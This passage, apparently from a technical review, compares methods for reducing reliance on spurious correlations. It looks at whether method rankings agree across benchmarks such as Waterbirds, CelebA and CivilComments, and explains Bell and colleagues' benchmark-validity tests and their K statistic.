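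On Colored MNIST, DiD raised LfF to 91.0% under mild bias, level with ERM, and to 90.5% under sparse bias, five points above ERM. On Corrupted CIFAR10, it brought LfF to 62.0% under mild bias and 54.8% under sparse bias, both still slightly below ERM. So DiD mostly reverses accuracy losses that ordinary training would have avoided. It is also sensitive to patch size. On Corrupted CIFAR10 with sparse bias, patches of size 8 raised LfF's average accuracy from 54.2% to 63.1%, but sizes 2, 4 and 16 gave between 53.7% and 55.4%. DiD's users must also know which features define the class in order to destroy them, and those features will be harder to identify for toxicity or disease than for digits.

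### How far the reversal extends

The milder versions of Colored MNIST are more biased than the data they imitate. If all colours are equally common, every colour in the mild version has a magnitude of 0.37, so the mild version has a prevalence of 1 at the threshold used for COCO and COMPAS. In the sparse version, the nine unpaired colours have a magnitude of 0.29, because the digit paired with the tenth colour almost never appears in them. Kuang and colleagues call these versions "low prevalence", which makes sense only with a threshold of about 0.4 or more. This does not necessarily vindicate LfF, which also failed on data with no bias, but the size of its loss on these versions is not a reliable guide to its performance on COCO.

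The results on natural benchmarks are more favourable to group inference. Kuang and colleagues tested JTT on CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The cue in MultiNLI is the presence of negation words, which are common in the contradictions. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Benchmark | ERM | JTT | JTT with DiD | Group DRO |
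|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 45.6% | 73.1% | 81.6% | 91.5% |
| CivilComments | 50.9% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.2% |
| MultiNLI | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.7% | 78.7% |

JTT gains 27.5 points on CelebA and 8.6 on CivilComments, but loses 3.4 on MultiNLI. The gains are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that existing methods are "incapable of handling real-world biases", and one of them is on CivilComments, which has the lowest prevalence of any dataset discussed here. On CelebA, however, JTT lowers average accuracy from 95.8% to 80.5%.

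Class imbalance may explain the difference. Blond people and toxic comments are rare in their datasets, so a first network's errors include many of them. Repeating those errors in training partly balances the classes, regardless of its effect on the spurious correlation. The digits in Colored MNIST and the three labels in MultiNLI are already roughly balanced, so they lack this benefit. The paper does not report JTT on the altered Colored MNIST or LfF on the three natural benchmarks, so its results can't settle whether this explanation is right.

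Tuning is another possible cause. Kuang and colleagues ran the competing methods with the default settings from the original papers and trained their image networks from random weights. On Waterbirds, whose bias is severe, LfF reached 50.0% in their experiments, below ERM's 56.5%, but it reached 79.1% in the comparison of eleven methods described earlier. A practitioner with a small validation set would notice a 20-point loss and could use ERM instead.

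Bias mitigation methods can also do worse than plain training when the bias is not mild. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) compared methods on UrbanCars using fixed CLIP features, and most had lower worst-group accuracy than a linear classifier with no mitigation. Newer papers on methods have not generally moved towards testing on mild bias. *BiasEdit* describes training sets in which every example follows the cue as "the most challenging setting", and *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) still ranks its method on what it calls the "four standard benchmarks".

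### Rare and weak cues that networks still use

Networks often learn spurious cues even when they are rare in the training data. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class in MNIST, in a similar set of clothing pictures and in CIFAR-10. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 10 percentage points. When the pattern was strong random noise, altering one to three of at least 50,000 training images was enough for a clear effect. Accuracy on unaltered test images barely changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

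Noise patterns are artificial and easy to learn, so Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with NICO++, a set of natural photographs sorted by object and context. They removed one context, such as autumn or water, from the training data, then put back a few pictures of it, all showing the same class of object. In five of nine trials, adding ten such pictures to a training set of tens of thousands significantly increased how often the network assigned other objects in that context to that class. Rare natural cues can therefore mislead a network, though less reliably than noise patterns.

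Cues can also be common and very weak. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns in MultiNLI and kept ten that correlated with a label. They then edited each pattern out of a sentence pair while preserving the relation between the sentences, and measured how much a trained classifier's prediction changed.

The largest effect came from one of the weakest cues. When two sentences share more than two words, the second follows from the first in 39% of cases, compared with 33% by chance. The magnitude of this correlation is only about 0.01, yet removing the overlap lowered the predicted probability of that label by 15.0 points. A far stronger cue is "always" or a similar word in the first sentence paired with "never" or a similar word in the second. Pairs with this cue are contradictions 83% of the time, but they make up only 1% of contradictions.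 The cue failed the test for reliance on both BERT and RoBERTa, the two language models in the study. This may only reflect a shortage of examples, because its estimated effect was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 for negation words, which passed.

On CivilComments, removing racial or ethnic identifiers lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 48.5 points, even though these identities have magnitudes of about 0.1 or less. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so that figure is an upper limit on the effect of the identifiers alone. Still, a threshold of 0.1 misses cues that networks use. A cue's frequency seems to matter as well as its magnitude.

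The largest later measurement of uncurated data also suggests that frequency matters. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in a collection of captioned web images used to train large image models. They then counted how often each gender appeared in images whose captions mentioned particular categories. A straight-line fit to these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in versions of CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion trained on the data. They did not calculate magnitude or prevalence as defined here, so COCO and COMPAS remain the main direct measurements.

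## Whether method rankings agree across benchmarks

LfF and ERM swapped ranks on Colored MNIST when only the strength of the spurious cue changed. The standard benchmarks differ in much more than cue strength, including input type, number of classes and smallest group size. Anyone choosing a method by its Waterbirds score needs to know whether it would also rank highly on CelebA or CivilComments. The best evidence comes from one large comparison that ran the same methods on all three.

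### SubpopBench and its rules

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced SubpopBench, a library of 20 training algorithms and 12 datasets, and trained over 10,000 models with it. (A different Yang and colleagues studied rare cues.) The datasets include Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments, MultiNLI, MetaShift, NICO++ and several medical collections. The paper calls all 12 "real-world", including Waterbirds.

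Nearly all the image models start from the same ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the main text models start from BERT. For each method and dataset, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings, then retrained with the best one using three random seeds. This avoids the differences in starting networks and tuning that often make scores from different papers hard to compare.

The rule for picking the best model depends on which group labels are available:

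- With group labels in both the training and the validation data, the rule is the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set itself.
- With group labels in the validation data only, it is the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.
- With no group labels, it is the highest worst-class accuracy on the validation set.

The first rule estimates the best score each method could reach, but it uses the test data to choose the model, so the scores are somewhat too high.

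The choice of stopping rule affects some benchmarks more than others. Stopping training at the highest overall validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 18.6 points on CelebA, 13.7 on CivilComments and 7.2 on Waterbirds, compared with the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy lowered it by 5.0, 3.2 and 0.8 points. The losses are probably smaller on Waterbirds because its makers balanced the backgrounds in the validation set.

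### The correlations between benchmarks

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, took the worst-group accuracies from the first setting and correlated them across methods for each pair of benchmarks. They used Pearson's $r$, which is 1 when the scores on two benchmarks lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. They found that benchmarks often disagree. The published scores give these values for four of the pairs:

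| Pair | $r$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA and CivilComments | 0.72 | 0.39 to 0.88 |
| Waterbirds and CivilComments | 0.45 | −0.01 to 0.75 |
| Waterbirds and CelebA | 0.38 | −0.09 to 0.71 |
| Waterbirds and NICO++ | −0.15 | −0.57 to 0.33 |

The two natural benchmarks agree with each other better than either agrees with Waterbirds, which is what one would expect if constructing the correlation distorted the ranking. But there are few methods, so the intervals are wide. The standard way to calculate them is to transform $r$ into

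$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ methods. The tables contain 19 methods, although Yang and colleagues count 20 and Bell and colleagues 22. For $r = 0.38$, $z$ is 0.40 and the margin is 0.49 either way, which converts back to the interval from −0.09 to 0.71. Three more methods would barely help, since with 22 the intervals for 0.38 and 0.72 would run from −0.05 to 0.69 and from 0.43 to 0.88.

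The intervals for 0.38 and 0.72 overlap from 0.39 to 0.71, so the apparent advantage of the natural pair is only suggestive. The formula also treats the methods as independent draws from a larger population, but several are close variants of each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### DFR on Waterbirds and NICO++

The most striking disagreement Bell and colleagues report is for DFR, which scores highest on Waterbirds (91.0%) and second lowest on NICO++ (23.7%). This disagreement is weaker evidence about spurious correlations than it seems.

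In SubpopBench, NICO++ has 60 classes and six contexts, such as grass or water, and some combinations of class and context have no training images. Yang and colleagues classify it as a test of generalising to unseen combinations and do not list spurious correlation among its problems. Each group has at most 50 test images. Four methods have a worst-group accuracy of exactly 40.0% with no variation between runs, as one would expect if a few images determined the score.

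DFR also has the lowest average accuracy of any method on NICO++, at 75.6% compared with 84.5% for ERM. DFR refits the last layer on validation data, and NICO++ has only about 145 validation images for each of its 60 classes. Too little data for refitting would explain the low accuracy even if spurious cues played no part.

Excluding DFR raises the correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ from −0.15 to 0.18. In the setting with no group labels, DFR ranks first on both Waterbirds (89.0%) and NICO++ (38.0%), so the reversal depends on the setting as well as the benchmark.

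### How much one method can change

The table lists the scores behind the other three correlations, with each method's rank in brackets.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 91.0 (1) | 90.4 (1) | 69.6 (10) |
| ReWeight | 86.9 (3) | 89.7 (2) | 72.5 (4) |
| CBLoss | 86.2 (4) | 89.4 (3) | 73.3 (2.5) |
| Group DRO | 78.6 (7.5) | 89.0 (4) | 70.6 (9) |
| ReSample | 77.7 (11) | 87.4 (5) | 73.3 (2.5) |
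| CRT | 79.7 (6) | 87.2 (6.5) | 71.1 (7) |
| ReWeightCRT | 78.4 (9) | 87.2 (6.5) | 71.0 (8) |
| LISA | 88.7 (2) | 86.5 (8) | 73.7 (1) |
| BSoftmax | 74.1 (15) | 83.3 (9) | 71.2 (6) |
| SqrtReWeight | 78.6 (7.5) | 82.4 (10) | 71.7 (5) |
| JTT | 72.0 (16) | 70.0 (11) | 64.3 (13) |
| CVaR DRO | 75.5 (12) | 64.1 (12) | 68.7 (11) |
| IRM | 74.5 (14) | 63.0 (13) | 63.2 (15) |
| ERM | 69.1 (19) | 62.6 (14) | 63.7 (14) |
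| LDAM | 71.0 (18) | 59.6 (15) | 37.4 (19) |
| Focal | 71.6 (17) | 59.1 (16) | 62.0 (16) |
| Mixup | 78.2 (10) | 57.8 (17) | 66.1 (12) |
| LfF | 75.2 (13) | 53.0 (18) | 51.0 (18) |
| MMD | 83.9 (5) | 24.4 (19) | 54.5 (17) |

ReWeight, SqrtReWeight, CBLoss, ReSample and BSoftmax adjust for how common each group is in different ways. CRT and ReWeightCRT do this only when retraining the last layer. Focal gives more weight to examples the network classifies poorly, LDAM enforces a wider margin for rare classes, and Mixup blends random pairs of examples. MMD trains the network to produce similar internal features in every domain.

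MMD ranks fifth on Waterbirds and last on CelebA, nearly 29 points below the next method. Pearson's $r$ is very sensitive to a point that far out. Spearman's rank correlation is less so, because it uses only the difference $d$ between a method's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For Waterbirds and CelebA, the squared differences add up to 466, so $\rho = 1 - 2796/6840 = 0.59$. MMD contributes $14^2 = 196$ of the 466, more than the next five methods together. Leaving it out has a large effect on one pair and hardly any on another:

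| Pair | $r$, all 19 | $r$, without MMD | $\rho$, all 19 | $\rho$, without MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA and CivilComments | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Waterbirds and CivilComments | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Waterbirds and CelebA | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

When MMD is excluded, Waterbirds predicts the CelebA ranking of the other 18 methods about as well as CivilComments does. MMD's failure on CelebA is consistent across three seeds, with a standard deviation of only 2.0 points, so it matters to anyone considering MMD. But one method's failure is a poor basis for a general claim about constructed benchmarks.

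### Agreement on the top ten, but not within it

The ten highest-ranked methods on CelebA are also the ten highest-ranked on CivilComments. On CelebA, a gap of 12.4 points separates tenth place from eleventh. Nine of the ten methods explicitly give more weight to rare or badly handled groups. The tenth, LISA, uses the group labels to decide which examples to blend.

Among these ten methods, the agreement disappears. The rank correlation is −0.23 between CelebA and CivilComments, 0.52 between Waterbirds and CelebA, and 0.05 between Waterbirds and CivilComments. With only ten methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so none of the three differs reliably from zero. Still, the high overall correlation between the natural benchmarks arises because both separate methods that rebalance the groups from methods that do not, so it does not help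 anyone choose among the methods that rebalance.

Correlations are lower for all three pairs in the setting without group labels. Across the 17 methods that Yang and colleagues tested in this setting, $r$ is 0.46 for CelebA and CivilComments, 0.30 for Waterbirds and CelebA, and 0.26 for Waterbirds and CivilComments. Without DFR, the correlation for Waterbirds and CelebA falls to 0.02.

### Simple balancing and the shared class imbalance

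If rebalancing explains the difference between good and bad scores, plain rebalancing should do about as well as more elaborate methods. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* tested this with four baselines, which balance either the classes or the groups, by discarding examples ("subsampling") or by drawing rare ones more often ("resampling"). It ran each method five times with each of 50 random combinations of settings. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

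| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| JTT | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.8% | 67.5% |
| Class resampling | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 67.5% | 68.0% |
| Class subsampling | No | 82.4% | 79.9% | 51.2% | 64.9% |
| Group resampling | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 71.8% | 68.9% |
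| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 69.9% | 78.0% |

The three methods that use group labels rank highest on every dataset, and their scores differ significantly only on MultiNLI. Group subsampling has the highest score on Waterbirds, even though it trains on only 224 of the 4,795 images, 56 from each group. It was also seven times as fast as Group DRO.

Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments each have a rare class, which makes up 23%, 15% and 11% of the training examples, respectively. A method that gives more weight to the rare class can therefore gain on all three, whether or not it reduces reliance on the cue. Class resampling, which uses no information about the cue, gained 3.2 points over ERM on CelebA and 6.2 on CivilComments, compared with 7.2 and 8.6 for Group DRO. These comparisons are rough, since the standard deviation for ERM on CelebA was 3.7 points. On Waterbirds, ERM was so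 well tuned that other methods could gain little over it.

MultiNLI is a useful check because its spurious correlation occurs naturally, like those in CelebA and CivilComments, but its three classes are equal in size. Class resampling gained only 0.4 points there, while Group DRO beat the next best method by 8.4. *Simple data balancing* suggests that this has to do with the cue itself, since negation words help the classifier on only a small proportion of the examples.

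In the SubpopBench scores, MultiNLI's method rankings agree only slightly more with those of the other two natural benchmarks than with those of Waterbirds, which is synthetic. Its rank correlation is 0.39 with CelebA, 0.46 with CivilComments and 0.35 with Waterbirds, whereas the correlation between CelebA and CivilComments is 0.78. With 19 methods, these differences are also uncertain, but they suggest that shared class imbalance explains agreement between benchmarks better than shared natural origin does.

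Yang and colleagues likewise list class imbalance as a problem in Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, but do not list spurious correlation for CivilComments. The cue is much weaker in CelebA and CivilComments than in Waterbirds, which could also make method rankings on those two benchmarks similar.

### How much reordering is noise

Bell and colleagues also ran the methods themselves, following the SubpopBench procedure but using the validation set to choose models. LISA came first on Waterbirds with 87.0%. DFR had led the published table with 91.0%, so its score fell by at least four points. The change in selection rule may explain part of this.

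The gaps between the top methods are very small. On Waterbirds, LISA leads ReWeight by 0.3 points, or about two photographs if the worst group is waterbirds on land. On CelebA, DFR leads CBLoss by 87.8% to 87.4%, a difference of less than one image among the 180 of blond men in the test set. On CivilComments, Group DRO leads ReSample by 72.53% to 72.50%. A different method ranks first on each benchmark, but repeating the experiment could easily change which ones do.

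Citybirds, one of the study's new datasets, gives an idea of how much method rankings may change between benchmarks of the same kind. Bell and colleagues made it with the Waterbirds code and the same group sizes, but used urban and rural scenes as backgrounds. ReWeight scored highest, at 90.5%. Of the other methods with reported scores, Group DRO came next at 89.5%, then LISA at 88.5%. On Waterbirds, LISA had beaten Group DRO by 2.2 points. If changing the backgrounds is enough to reverse their order, a similar reversal between Waterbirds and CelebA needs no special explanation.

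Scores for the same method also vary widely between papers. On Waterbirds, ERM scores 85.5% in *Simple data balancing* but 69.1% in SubpopBench. Group DRO scores 78.6% in SubpopBench, 84.8% in the runs by Bell and colleagues, and 87.1% in *Simple data balancing*. It ties for seventh in SubpopBench, where 87.1% would have placed it third.

Random seeds add further noise, especially for the weaker methods. In SubpopBench, JTT's score on CelebA has a standard deviation of 10.2 points over three runs. A score one standard deviation below the mean would move JTT from eleventh place to fourteenth.

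Pretraining matters even more for some methods. Yang and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with 11 combinations of network, pretraining method and pretraining data. With group labels available, ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranged from 39.6% to 82.7%. DFR beat ERM with all 11 combinations, by between 4.8 and 37.8 points. The order of JTT and ERM depended on the combination, with JTT ahead in six cases, behind in four and tied in one.

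### Result tables from 2025 and 2026

Papers that propose new methods now often report results on both constructed and natural benchmarks. In the tables by Park and colleagues, their method, SCER, is first or tied for first on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift, Colored MNIST, CivilComments and MultiNLI. SCER's lead on both kinds of data is weak evidence that rankings agree, because a new method usually comes first in the paper that introduces it. The order of the other methods is more informative.

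Two of those methods, PDE and ElRep, score well on Waterbirds and CelebA but poorly on some other benchmarks. PDE scores 90.3% on Waterbirds and 91.0% on CelebA, but 78.1% on MetaShift and 65.8% on MultiNLI, below ERM on both. ElRep, which penalises large values in a network's final features, scores 88.8% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, but only 46.5% on Colored MNIST and 72.1% on MetaShift. For both methods, Park and colleagues copied the Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments scores from the papers that introduced them, and ran the remaining benchmarks themselves. All the poor results come from the new runs, so they may reflect less careful tuning as much as any difference between the benchmarks, though PDE did well in the new runs on Colored MNIST.

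Comparisons often mix results obtained under different conditions. *SAGE* (2026) reports three runs of its own method and of ERM, but takes the other baselines' results from their original papers. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports results from the last epoch of training, whereas SubpopBench uses the best checkpoint, so their scores are not directly comparable either.

A table from October 2026 covers more methods. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, list 11 methods with scores on all four of the benchmarks considered here. Their own method, POTER, gives more weight to training examples that resemble a small reference set drawn mostly or entirely from minority groups. LEIA adapts a network that has already been trained. Each benchmark has a different leader:

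| Method | Rank on Colored MNIST | Rank on Waterbirds | Rank on CelebA | Rank on CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 1 | 7 | 5.5 | 2 |
| POTER | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| PDE | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| LEIA | 9 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

The leads are again small, between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The paper also reports different scores for AFR, which retrains the last layer with more weight on high-loss examples, on the same Waterbirds data. AFR has 90.4% in the main comparison and 88.3% in the noise-free column of a later one. It ranks fourth of the 11 methods with the first score and would rank eighth with the second.

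One disagreement in this table, between Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, is far too large to be noise. LEIA, AFR and a version of DFR that refits the last layer on training data score 90.2–90.7% on Waterbirds but only 53.5–59.8% on Colored MNIST, where six other methods score above 71%. All three build on a network trained beforehand. On Waterbirds, that network already recognises birds from its pretraining. On Colored MNIST, colour predicts the noisy training labels better than shape does, so the network probably learns too little about shape for a later correction to use. Both benchmarks are constructed, so the difference between constructed and natural data can't explain this disagreement.

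The next table compares rank correlations from the four sources. It leaves out SCER and POTER because their developers had more reason to tune them well than to tune competing methods well.

| Source | Methods | Waterbirds and CelebA | Waterbirds and CivilComments | CelebA and CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 19 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| *Simple data balancing* | 7 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
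| Park and colleagues | 6 | 0.77 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| Jo and colleagues | 10 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Of all the benchmark pairs, the two natural benchmarks have the most similar method rankings in two of the tables and the least similar in the other two. Colored MNIST's agreement with other benchmarks is no more consistent. In the scores listed by Jo and colleagues, its rank correlation is 0.71 with CelebA but 0.13 with Waterbirds, the other constructed benchmark. In those listed by Park and colleagues, it is 0.77 with CivilComments and 0.03 with CelebA.

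With six or seven methods, moving one a few places can change a rank correlation by several tenths, so the individual values mean little. The sources also overlap, because Park and colleagues took most of their baselines from SubpopBench. But if constructing spurious correlations systematically distorted rankings, the two natural benchmarks should be the pair that agrees best in most of the tables, and they are in only half.

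## Statistical tests of what each benchmark measures

If two benchmarks rank methods differently, one of them may be a poor test of reliance on a cue. Bell and colleagues found only weak correlations between several of the standard benchmarks, then proposed three requirements for a valid benchmark and calculated a score for each. Constructed benchmarks score about as well as natural ones, though the scores are quite uncertain.

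### The three requirements

Bell and colleagues' first requirement, ERM Failure, is that a network trained by ERM should do clearly worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise, a mitigation method has nothing to fix. The score is the standard deviation of the network's accuracies across groups. For example, an ERM network with accuracies of 99.3%, 96.3%, 73.3% and 72.6% on the four Waterbirds groups scores 12.5 points.

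Discriminative Power means that different methods get different results. Its score is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.

A benchmark has Convergent Validity if it agrees more with benchmarks whose spurious correlations cause similar difficulty than with other benchmarks. Bell and colleagues measure agreement as Pearson's $r$ between the methods' scores on two benchmarks, and difficulty with a statistic they call $K$. For each benchmark, they plot its agreement with every other benchmark against the difference in $K$ and fit a straight line. The score is the negative of the slope, so a score of 0.41 means that $r$ falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference in $K$.

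A benchmark can meet the first requirement without having a usable cue. Bell and colleagues built a control dataset, Animals vs. Plants, from photographs taken in Europe and Asia, with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. The continent is the supposed cue, but a linear classifier using a pretrained network's features could not identify it better than chance. ERM's accuracy still varied across the groups, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, and Bell and colleagues count the dataset as meeting the requirement. The rarity of one class may explain the variation.

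The test for Discriminative Power does not account for noise. MetaShift passes with a standard deviation of 2.95 points across methods, but its reported accuracies are consistent with a worst group of only 65 photographs, where an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 5.0 points. The test also has no fixed threshold. ImageNetBG, a nine-class selection of ImageNet photographs, fails at 2.16 points, and Animals vs. Plants passes at 2.96.

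### Why mutual information is not enough

To compare benchmarks by difficulty, Bell and colleagues needed a measure of how much the spurious correlation contributes to it. They argue that this depends on how often the cue and the label occur together, how easily a network can learn the cue, and how easily it can learn the label. A common measure of spurious correlation is the mutual information between label $Y$ and cue $A$:

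$$I(Y;A) = \sum_{y,a} P(y,a)\,\ln\frac{P(y,a)}{P(y)\,P(a)}$$

Mutual information between the label and the spurious attribute reflects only how often they occur together. Bell and colleagues illustrate this with a greyscale network on Colored MNIST. In the usual training data, colour matches the label 85% of the time, which gives a mutual information of 0.27. If the network first converts the images to greyscale, it can no longer use colour, but the mutual information is still 0.27 because the labels and colour annotations have not changed.

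The same problem arises with photographs. Animals vs. Plants and Waterbirds have the same group sizes, so both have a mutual information of 0.37, but only Waterbirds has a cue that a network can easily use. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022) had already argued that difficulty depends on both the data and the model, so nobody can determine it from the dataset alone.

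### Deriving K

$K$ compares two networks that differ only in their training loss. One is an ERM network. The other uses a reweighted loss, in which each example's weight is inversely proportional to the size of its group, so that relying on the cue no longer pays. Bell and colleagues calculate how probable each network considers the correct labels in the worst test group, and take the logarithm of the ratio:

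$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}, M_{RW})}{P(Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}, M_{ERM})}$$

The likelihood of a set of labels is the product of the probabilities of the individual labels, so its logarithm is a sum. Divided by the number of images $n$, this becomes

$$K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ln p_{RW}(y_i \mid x_i) - \ln p_{ERM}(y_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

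which is the ERM network's average cross-entropy loss on the worst group minus the reweighted network's. The published formula does not include the division by $n$, but the reported values are so small that they only make sense as averages. A $K$ of 1.32 then means that the reweighted network gives the correct label about 3.7 times as much probability as the ERM network does, in a geometric average. Bell and colleagues call $K$ a Bayes factor, although that term usually refers to a ratio averaged over all possible parameter values.

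For Colored MNIST, one can calculate $K$ by hand for networks that learn the probabilities perfectly. The worst group contains images whose colour conflicts with the label. The shape matches the label in 75% of them.

| | Shape matches the label | Shape conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the worst group | 75% | 25% |
| Probability of the correct label, ERM | 34.6% | 5.6% |
| Probability of the correct label, reweighted | 75% | 25% |

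$$K = 0.75\,\ln\frac{0.75}{0.346} + 0.25\,\ln\frac{0.25}{0.056} \approx 0.96$$

If colour matches the label 80% of the time instead of 85%, the result is 0.71. Bell and colleagues measured 0.80 with real networks. For a greyscale network, both kinds of training give the same probabilities, so $K$ is 0, as it should be.

### How K responds to changes in the images

Bell and colleagues checked $K$ on altered versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. On both, $K$ rose as they strengthened the correlation. On Waterbirds, adding noise to the backgrounds lowered $K$, because the backgrounds became harder to use as a cue, while adding noise to the birds raised it. Replacing the backgrounds with plain grey had the same effect as replacing them with pure noise, so the result does not depend on networks memorising noise patterns. When the backgrounds were uncorrelated with the birds, background noise did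 not lower $K$.

Mutual information also rose with the correlation, but it did not change with either kind of image noise, so $K$ detects something that mutual information does not.

$K$ also depends on accurate group labels. When Bell and colleagues flipped a growing share of the background annotations, $K$ became less able to detect the correlation. Changes to the training settings mattered less. $K$ values calculated with other learning rates and batch sizes had a correlation above 0.9 with the original values, and replacing the reweighted network with one trained by Group DRO gave a correlation of 0.97.

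### Constructed and natural benchmarks side by side

The table gives the scores of all the benchmarks in the study. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays, with patients' race and gender as cues. Citybirds is the version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds.

| Benchmark | Origin of the correlation | K | ERM Failure | Discriminative Power | Convergent Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
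| Waterbirds | Constructed | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | Constructed | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| Colored MNIST | Constructed | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | Natural | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | Natural | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | Natural | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| MultiNLI | Natural | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | Natural | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
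| MetaShift | Selectively sampled | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| Animals vs. Plants | Selectively sampled | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| NICO++ | Selectively sampled | −0.47 | 11.14 | not given | not given |

Whether a benchmark's correlation is synthetic or naturally occurring does not determine whether the benchmark is valid. CelebA and CivilComments, whose correlations occur naturally, have convergent validity scores between those of Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, whose correlations are synthetic. Bell and colleagues reject MultiNLI, ImageNetBG and Animals vs. Plants, none of which has a synthetic correlation, but Animals vs. Plants is their own control and was unlikely to pass. MultiNLI's creators did not design it to test spurious correlations, and Bell and colleagues criticize its later use for that purpose.

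$K$ measures how much reweighting helps, so MultiNLI's negative $K$ does not prove that its cue is harmless; another method may still improve accuracy. In *Simple data balancing*, group resampling raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by only 2.0 points over ERM, while Group DRO raised it by 10.4.

A high Discriminative Power score can also be misleading. Colored MNIST has one of the highest scores, at 22.45 points, even though its label noise leaves the best methods nearly tied.

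### Why the weaker correlation in CelebA gives the larger K

CelebA has a lower correlation coefficient than Waterbirds (0.31 versus 0.87) and lower mutual information (0.06 versus 0.37), but its $K$ is almost twice as large.

A simple model helps explain this. Suppose an image in the worst group is $L$ times as probable under its correct label as under the other one, given the cue. Let $R$ be the number of training images with the same cue and the other label for each image in the worst group. A perfectly calibrated ERM network then gives the correct label a probability of $L/(L+R)$, and a reweighted one gives it $L/(L+1)$. For this image,

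$$K = \ln\frac{L+R}{L+1}$$

This formula does not include the low share of blond people among women, which weakens the overall correlation in CelebA. For blond men, $R$ is 48.2, the number of other men for each blond one. For waterbirds on land, it is 62.5. Waterbirds would therefore have the larger $K$ if the images were equally clear. Its $K$ is smaller, which suggests that the birds are easier to recognise than the hair colour, perhaps because the pretraining data included many birds. An $L$ of about 3.8 would produce CelebA's $K$, and an $L$ of about 21 would produce that of Waterbirds.

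Under the model, $K$ also partly measures class imbalance. If gender had no link to hair colour but blond people were just as rare, $R$ would be 5.7, and an $L$ of 3.8 would still give a $K$ of about 0.7. The corresponding $K$ for Waterbirds is about 0.1. Subtracting these values would leave CelebA ahead, but by less. Real networks are not perfectly calibrated, so these figures are only rough. Replacing the ERM network with one trained on balanced classes would remove the effect of rare labels from $K$ more directly.

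Bell and colleagues think nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, despite its good scores, because its binary gender labels reinforce harmful views about gender.

### Choosing a method by the nearest benchmark

If similar benchmarks favour similar methods, someone with a new dataset could calculate its $K$, find the valid benchmark with the closest $K$, and use the method that performs best on it. Bell and colleagues compared this approach with the simpler ones of choosing the method with the best average across all benchmarks, which is always Group DRO, or across only the valid ones, which is always ReSample.

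The table gives the worst-group accuracy of each choice. The test data include Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from around the world. It has 42 object classes, and the cue is the geographic region.

| Test dataset | Group DRO | ReSample | Nearest benchmark and its best method | Accuracy of that method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22% | 85.37% | CheXpert, CBLoss | 87.41% |
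| CheXpert | 71.82% | 74.21% | Citybirds, ReWeight | 73.95% |
| Citybirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | Waterbirds, LISA | 88.52% |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83% | 70.99% | Waterbirds, LISA | 71.09% |
| MetaShift | 75.90% | 80.00% | Colored MNIST, LISA | 72.31% |
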